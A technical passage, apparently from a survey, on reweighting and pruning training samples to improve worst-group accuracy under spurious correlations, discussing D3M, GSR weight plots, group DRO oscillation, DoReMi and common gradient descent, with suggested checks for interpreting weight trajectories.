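The methods so far spread weight over all or most of the samples. Another option is to give some majority samples a weight of zero and keep the other weights unchanged. This can still change a large network that fits all its training data, while only lowering the weights may have no effect. Balancing by removal chooses which samples to drop at random, and often discards most of the data.

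Choosing which samples to remove is an old idea. Preferential sampling, a variant of Kamiran and Calders' method, first ranks the samples with a classifier. It then removes samples nearest the decision boundary from groups that are too large and duplicates those nearest the boundary in groups that are too small. Kamiran and Calders reasoned that past discrimination is most likely to have affected borderline cases.

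#### Removing the samples that harm the worst groups

Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues (2024), in *Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)*, choose samples by their estimated effect on each group. They approximate a trained network's score on a validation image as a sum of contributions, one from each training sample. Averaging over the images in a validation group gives a sample's contribution $\tau_{g,i}$ to group $g$. The sample's overall score is

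$$A_i=\frac{\sum_g e^{\ell_g}\,\tau_{g,i}}{\sum_g e^{\ell_g}},$$

where $\ell_g$ is the original network's loss on the group, so groups with high loss count for more. D3M removes every sample with a negative score and trains a new network on the rest. Like GSR, it needs group labels only for the validation data, but it judges all the samples once instead of updating their weights step by step.

The clearest example is CelebA-Age, a version of CelebA in which the task is to tell young people from old and gender is the spurious attribute. It has 40,000 majority photographs and 10,000 minority ones. Balancing by removal discards 30,000. D3M discards about 10,000, or 12,500 going by the paper's statement that it removes 2.4 times fewer than balancing does. Even if all of these came from the majority groups, those groups would still make up roughly three-quarters of the remaining data.

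These are the worst-group accuracies that Jain and colleagues report, in percent:

| Method | CelebA-Age | CelebA (blond hair) | Waterbirds | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 56.7 | 45.9 | 57.9 | 67.2 |
| Groups balanced by removal | 68.5 | 88.3 | 85.5 | 67.8 |
| Groups balanced by sampling | 75.6 | 88.4 | 81.2 | 68.4 |
| D3M | 75.6 | 90.0 | 87.2 | 76.0 |
| Group DRO | 74.8 | 90.6 | 72.5 | 77.7 |

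On CelebA-Age, D3M left the group sizes far from equal but did as well as balanced sampling and seven points better than balanced removal. This supports the view that balance isn't necessary, even when training can change all of the network's weights.

The other columns are weaker evidence. The table gives no measure of variation between runs. Group DRO's 72.5% on Waterbirds is also far below the 91.4% that Sagawa and colleagues obtained, so the training set-up may not have suited every method. On MultiNLI, group DRO's score is identical to the one in earlier papers, so it may come from different training runs.

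The choice of samples contributes to D3M's result. When Jain and colleagues removed majority photographs at random, worst-group accuracy improved less per photograph removed than it did with D3M. If D3M removes only majority photographs, both procedures leave the same total number of them after the same number of removals, so the difference must come from which photographs remain.

Part of the gain may come from correcting for labelling errors. The lowest scores went to sets such as young people with grey hair and old people with bushy eyebrows, and many of those photographs had wrong labels, such as grey hair for a person who was platinum blond. Removing every photograph in the five sets with the lowest average scores, instead of only selected photographs, raised worst-group accuracy from 56.7% to 68.4%.

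D3M also assumes that the samples' contributions add up, although removing one sample can change the effect of removing another. Jain and colleagues found that removing every sample with a negative score removes slightly too many, and that searching for the best number to remove could improve accuracy further.

#### A few samples can create the correlation

Mulchandani and Kim (2025), in *Severing Spurious Correlations with Data Pruning*, argue that a network learns a spurious correlation mainly from a small number of samples. Using CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, they measured each image's difficulty by a network's error on it early in training. They then drew a line through the centre of 100 images from one class. At test time, they drew the same line on images from another class and counted how many the network misclassified as the first class.

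The network relied heavily on the line when the 100 training images were the hardest ones, but little or not at all when they were the easiest. The number of images with the line was the same in both cases, so group totals can't explain the difference. This is plausibly because the line lowers the loss much more on images the network can't already classify than on images it can.

They also describe a case in which the minority's weight can't be raised because the group has no training samples. The task is to tell men from women, and in the training set 10% of the men wear glasses and none of the women do. When no one in the training set wore glasses, the network was highly accurate on women with glasses, but adding just a few men with glasses lowered that accuracy sharply. The only option here is to lower or remove the weight of the men with glasses, or of the few among them who do the most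 harm.

Methods that look for errors don't help here either. Glasses are too weak a signal to separate samples with them from samples without, even when half of the men wear them. Mulchandani and Kim therefore remove a small part of the training data without trying to identify the spurious attribute. They report that this method also achieves state-of-the-art results on standard benchmarks.

Harmful samples are harder to find outside such experiments. In the CIFAR-10 test, Mulchandani and Kim could measure an image's difficulty before adding the line, but a Waterbirds image always comes with its background. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, show that the usual difficulty scores for such images mostly reflect the background, because networks learn it first. In their simplified model, if the background is a strong enough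 signal, every majority sample has a lower expected loss than every minority sample early in training, however clear the bird is. Removing the "hardest" images by such a score would therefore remove the minority groups first. Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe (2025), in *DROP*, also warn that existing methods for discarding training data can produce highly biased classifiers.

Fazla and Hashemi avoid this problem by training two networks. They train the first to rely on the background by raising the weight of the samples that are easiest for it. They train the second with the first one's predictions added to its own, so it improves most by learning about the bird. Each image then has one difficulty score for its background and another for its bird, and neither requires group labels.

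Standard training on the 10% of Waterbirds selected with these scores improved worst-group accuracy by 11.33% over standard training on the full dataset. Only 56 images show waterbirds on land, so they make up at most 12% of the roughly 480 selected. The groups therefore cannot be equal in size, although weighting the loss could still give each group the same total weight.

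## What plots of the weights during training show

For a method that learns sample weights, the weight trajectory plots each group's total weight after every training step, with one line per group. Drawing it requires group labels for the weighted samples, even if the method doesn't use those labels, as in GSR.

Qiao and colleagues draw this plot for their best GSR run on each of the four benchmarks. The minority groups' totals rise. Majority groups with a clear spurious correlation, such as landbirds on land, generally lose weight, but some majority groups do not. The lines don't meet, so the groups end with different totals.

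Whether a group's line rises or falls is weak evidence about balance, because a method that went all the way to equal totals would also raise the small groups and lower the largest ones. A rising majority line doesn't count against balance either, since waterbirds on water start at about 22% and would have to rise to reach 25%. Only the levels of the lines at the step whose model is kept help show whether equal totals are necessary.

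### What a group total hides

A line that plots a group's total weight doesn't show how that weight is distributed within the group. Landbirds on land make up about 350 of the 479 Waterbirds images that GSR reweights. If they had 40% of the weight, the line would be at the same height whether that weight was spread equally over all of them or concentrated on 35. The effective sample size within the group would be about 350 in the first case and at most 35 in the second. The line can also stay flat while weight moves from one image to another in the same group.

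For this reason, Qiao and colleagues also plot the distribution of individual weights in each group, which is how they found that weights vary widely within groups. They smooth these distributions, but with about six waterbirds on land, the curve's shape for that group depends heavily on the amount of smoothing. One dot per image would be easier to interpret.

The lines are also accurate only if the group labels are correct. One of the most heavily weighted images shows a waterbird against a mix of land and water, and Qiao and colleagues argue that it belongs to the minority despite its annotation. If its background is annotated as "water", the plot counts its large weight toward a majority group.

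### Plots over a tuning parameter

Qiu and colleagues also plot group totals, but against AFR's tuning parameter $\gamma$ instead of time. Each value of $\gamma$ gives one fixed weighting, so the lines connect different training runs. The lines begin at class balance rather than at the proportions of the data.

Such a plot shows which group totals the formula can produce, but not which of them an optimisation would settle on. Qiu and colleagues add a plot of the effective sample size, which drops steeply until $\gamma$ is about 6 and then levels off.

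### Where the lines start and stop

GSR starts with equal sample weights, so each group's total weight is initially proportional to its number of samples. Unequal totals at the end of training could be left over from these initial weights.

GSR makes this more likely by cutting the step size tenfold every 30 steps. If every step were as long as the settings allow, the first 30 of 100 steps would cover 90% of the total distance. The lines flatten afterwards whether or not the weights have reached their best values.

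The two-group example, with losses $t^2$ for A and $(t-1)^2+0.2$ for B, shows the effect. Let B start with 5% of the weight and use a step size of 0.01. As before, each update lowers whichever loss is higher. B's share of the weight is then:

| After step | Step size cut tenfold every 30 steps | Constant step size |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% |
| 30 | 36% | 36% |
| 60 | 38% | 53% |
| 100 | 38% | 60% |

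With the cuts, the line appears to converge with most of the weight on A, but the best weighting gives B 60%. A plot of the first run alone would therefore wrongly suggest that A should have more weight than B.

The settings that Qiao and colleagues list for MultiNLI limit how far GSR's weights can move. GSR caps the length of the gradient at 0.01 and multiplies it by a step size of 0.1, so each of the first 30 steps can change the weight vector by at most 0.001. All 50 steps together can move it by at most 0.032, ignoring rescaling. The nearest weighting with equal group totals is 0.018 from the start, so GSR could have reached balance, but only if more than half of the permitted movement had gone straight towards it. On Waterbirds, the limit is so loose that a single step could reach balance.

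#### The chosen step

GSR keeps the classifier with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data, so the weights behind the reported accuracy can come from any training step, not just the last. A useful plot would mark the step that GSR selected.

The choice of step is also noisy. The validation half of Waterbirds has about 67 waterbirds on land, so one image changes the accuracy for that group by about 1.5 points. Many steps may tie, and GSR's pseudocode lets a later step replace an earlier one that did equally well. The same validation data also determined the step size and the number of steps, so they influenced the shape of the lines as well as which point was chosen.

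#### Six images

A random tenth of the Waterbirds training set contains 5.6 waterbirds on land on average, with a standard deviation of 2.2. One split could easily contain three and another nine, in which case the line for this group would start at 0.6% in one plot and 1.9% in the other. For six images to hold a quarter of the weight, each would need about 4% of the total, 20 times its starting weight.

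Qiao and colleagues report that the most heavily weighted images tend to be the same across runs. But all five runs used the same split, so this doesn't show that another set of waterbirds on land would produce a similar line.

### When the totals change but the model does not

Suppose a model fits a single number by least squares. Group A has samples with values 0 and 1, and group B has samples with values 0.4 and 0.6. If the two samples in each group have equal weights, the fitted number is 0.5 however the total weight is split between the groups. A plot could therefore show A's share of the weight falling from 90% to 10% while the model does not change.

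The fitted number can also change while both lines stay flat. If each group has half the weight and all of B's half moves to the sample at 0.6, the fitted number rises to 0.55.

GSR has the same kind of freedom on CelebA, so two runs could end with different group totals and the same classifier.

Large changes in the weights may also have no effect in a network that fits every training sample. Sagawa and colleagues found that, at default settings, group DRO did no better than standard training on CelebA and only slightly better on MultiNLI, where worst-group test accuracy was 66.4% for group DRO and 65.7% for standard training. On Waterbirds, however, worst-group accuracy was 76.9% for group DRO and 60.0% for standard training, although both classified every training image correctly. This 17-point gap is much larger than the sampling error on 642 test images, though Sagawa and colleagues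 describe the two methods as performing similarly. The weights may therefore matter even in a network that fits every training sample, but a plot of the weights can't show whether they did.

### Why group DRO's weights can oscillate

Group DRO keeps raising a group's weight while that group's loss is the highest, but the model takes time to respond. By the time the losses are equal, the weight may be too high. Another group then has the highest loss, and the weights move back.

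Large steps have the same effect even when the model is fully retrained after each weight update. In the two-group example, raising the step size from 1 to 6 stops B's weight from settling. The weight goes from 0.50 to 0.77, 0.31, 0.94 and 0.21, and eventually alternates between about 0.96 and 0.24. The worst-group loss is 0.92 when the weight is near 0.96 and 0.78 when it is near 0.24, compared with 0.36 at the best weight.

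The average of 0.96 and 0.24 is 0.60, the best weight, and the update rule explains why. At each step, the logarithm of the ratio between the two weights changes by the step size times the difference between the losses. Over a full cycle the ratio returns to its earlier value, so the loss differences must add up to zero. In this example the difference is $1.2-2w$, where $w$ is B's weight, and it averages zero only if $w$ averages 0.60.

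Sagawa and colleagues prove a guarantee for convex losses, but it likewise applies to the model averaged over all steps and does not limit how bad the model at the last step can be. If the plotted weights oscillate, their final values depend on when training stopped, so the average over several cycles is a better guide. The guarantee does not cover a whole neural network, for which averaging the parameters from different steps may give a poor model.

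### Training a new model on the averaged weights

Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, use averaged group weights to choose the training data for language models. Their groups are domains, meaning sources of text such as Wikipedia or GitHub. The method has three steps:

1. Train a small reference model on some initial mixture of domains.
2. Train a second small model, the proxy, with group DRO. The loss for each domain is the proxy's excess loss over the reference model, and all domains start with equal weights.
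3. Average the domain weights over all steps of the proxy's training, and train a new, usually larger, model on data sampled in those proportions.

The third step is a better test than a plot because it uses fixed weights in a fresh model. That model's results can't depend on how the weights changed during the proxy's training.

Xie and colleagues tested this on the Pile, a collection of text from 22 domains. With a proxy model of 280 million parameters, the share of Pile-CC, a set of web pages, rose from 11% in the default mixture to 61%, while the share of scientific papers from one large archive fell from 10.5% to 0.4%. A model with 8 billion parameters trained on the new mixture predicted text better in all 22 domains than one trained on the default mixture, including those whose share had fallen. Xie and colleagues suggest that very easy and very unpredictable domains need few samples,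 and that what a model learns from the other domains carries over to them.

They also compared the proxy with a new model of the same size. The measure is log-perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better:

| Model | Parameters | Worst domain | Average over domains | Domains better than default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default mixture | 280 million | 2.39 | 2.32 | |
| Proxy | 280 million | 2.33 | 2.27 | 19 of 22 |
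| New model, averaged weights | 280 million | 2.19 | 2.13 | 22 of 22 |
| Default mixture | 1 billion | 1.94 | 1.87 | |
| Proxy | 1 billion | 2.11 | 2.02 | 0 of 22 |
| New model, averaged weights | 1 billion | 1.92 | 1.83 | 19 of 22 |

The larger proxy did worse than the default model in every domain, yet its averaged weights still produced a better model. So a proxy can perform poorly during the optimisation and still produce good weights. Xie and colleagues suspect that the proxy does worse because its training multiplies the loss by the weights, while the new model trains on data sampled in proportion to them.

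However, the averaged weights depend on the proxy model as well as the data. The smaller proxy added the most weight to Pile-CC, while the proxy with 1 billion parameters added the most to OpenWebText, a different set of web pages. Although the two mixtures were quite different, both improved the model with 8 billion parameters over the same baseline in all 22 domains. The mixture from the smaller proxy improved it more.

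The weights also depend on the reference model. On another collection, Xie and colleagues ran the method in rounds, training each new reference model on the previous round's mixture. Between the first and second rounds, the share of forum text fell from 16% to 4% and the share of conversations rose from 10% to 22%. The weights changed almost no further in the third round. A model trained on the first round's mixture was only about as accurate as one trained on equal domain weights. The second round's mixture performed as well as weights that other researchers had tuned on the same kind of evaluation tasks.

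That comparison with equal weights concerns average accuracy on language tasks, so it is weak evidence about worst-group accuracy in a classifier. Excess loss is also a different criterion from raw loss.

### When a noisy group takes all the weight

A rising line in a plot of group weights can mean that some of the group's labels are wrong, rather than that a neglected group is getting the weight it needs. In *Focus on the Common Good*, Piratla, Netrapalli and Sarawagi (2021) trained a linear classifier on three groups of 450, 450 and 100 samples, after flipping 20% of the training labels in one of the large groups. The classifier could not fit the wrong labels, so this group always had the highest loss, and group DRO gave it all the weight.

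Group DRO gave more weight to the group with the highest training loss, as its objective requires. But the test labels were correct, so that group did not need more weight.

Piratla and colleagues compare group DRO with their own method, common gradient descent (CGD). It raises the weight of groups whose gradients point in a similar direction to those of the other groups, so that training on them helps the rest. They plotted the weights of both methods in two further settings. In one, the correct boundary rotates by 30 degrees from each group to the next. In the other, a spurious feature always matches the label in the first group, always contradicts it in the third, and is only weakly related to it in the second. The losses are averages over six runs:

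| Setting | Group sizes | Group DRO's weight | CGD's weight | Worst test loss, group DRO | Worst test loss, CGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels in the first group | 450, 450, 100 | All on the first | Not concentrated on the first | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Rotated boundaries | 499, 499, 2 | Half on the first, half on the third | Mostly on the second | 0.77 | 0.59 |
| Spurious feature | 490, 490, 20 | Split between the first and third | Mostly on the second | 0.70 | 0.43 |

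The setting with rotated boundaries is the most useful for interpreting plots of the weights. The best compromise in this setting is the second group's boundary. Training on the second group alone can produce this boundary, and so can giving the two outer groups equal weight, because their errors then cancel. The plots for these two methods look nothing alike, even though both methods can produce the same classifier.

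Group DRO's solution was worse because half of its weight was on two samples, which gives an effective sample size of about 8. Training on the second group alone would give 499. The variance of the fitted parameters between runs was also about five times as high with group DRO (0.41 against 0.08).

On real data, CGD's lead was smaller. Its worst-group accuracy was 3.9 points higher than group DRO's on both Waterbirds and CelebA, and 0.5 points lower on MultiNLI.

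GSR could have the same problem if the noise were in the target set, because it would keep assigning importance to a target group with many wrong labels.

### Checks that turn a plot into evidence

Several experiments can separate the possible explanations for a set of unequal lines:

| Check | If the result is… | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Plot each group's accuracy beside its total | Accuracy changes along with the totals: the weights may be the cause | Accuracy stays flat while the totals move: that part of the movement had no visible effect |
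| Start from equal group totals | The totals return to the same unequal values: the original start did not cause them | The totals end elsewhere: with equal accuracy, both weightings work; with higher accuracy, the first run ended at poor weights |
| Train a new model with the final or averaged weights fixed | Accuracy is the same: fixed weights are enough | Accuracy drops: the original result depended on how the weights changed during training |
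| Equalise the totals and keep the ratios within groups | Accuracy is the same or higher: the unequal totals were not needed | Accuracy drops: the unequal totals helped, given these ratios |
| Shuffle the weights within each group | Accuracy is the same: it does not matter which samples have the large weights | Accuracy drops: the choice of samples matters |
| Repeat with new seeds and new splits | The totals are similar: they reflect the data and the method, not one sample | The totals differ: with equal accuracy, many totals work; with varying accuracy, the optimisation is unstable |

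Plotting accuracy is the easiest check. On CelebA, Qiu and colleagues showed each group's total weight next to its training accuracy, which revealed the harm from putting too much weight on blond women. Sagawa and colleagues plotted each group's training and validation accuracy over time, which showed the gap between the two for blond men. It is best to plot accuracy on samples that influenced neither the weights nor the choice of step.

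GSR already refits the last layer to convergence after every change of the weights, so training a new model with the same weights would give the same classifier. Retraining is a more useful check for group DRO and for methods that update a whole network, because their final model also depends on earlier weights.

Making the group totals equal is the most direct test of whether the model needs unequal ones. On Waterbirds, this means multiplying each weight by 25% and dividing by its group's total. The weights still sum to one, so the penalty keeps the same relative strength. Even if accuracy dropped, sample weights optimised under equal totals might do as well as the original weights.

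Shuffling the weights within each group is a cleaner test of whether it matters which samples get more weight than making them equal. Equal weights also raise the effective sample size, so any change in accuracy could come from lower variance. Shuffling leaves both each group's total weight and the effective sample size unchanged.

These checks take little compute for a last layer. Qiao and colleagues timed one fit at between 0.16 and 0.7 seconds, so hundreds of shuffles would take minutes. Starting from equal totals takes only one more full run. New splits take more compute because the held-out samples change, so the network has to learn its features again without them.

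To compare two weightings, one should test both classifiers on the same images and count the images that only one gets right. Suppose they disagree on 30 of the 642 waterbirds on land in the test set, and the first is right on 20 of those. Its accuracy on this group is 1.6 points higher, but a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about one time in ten.
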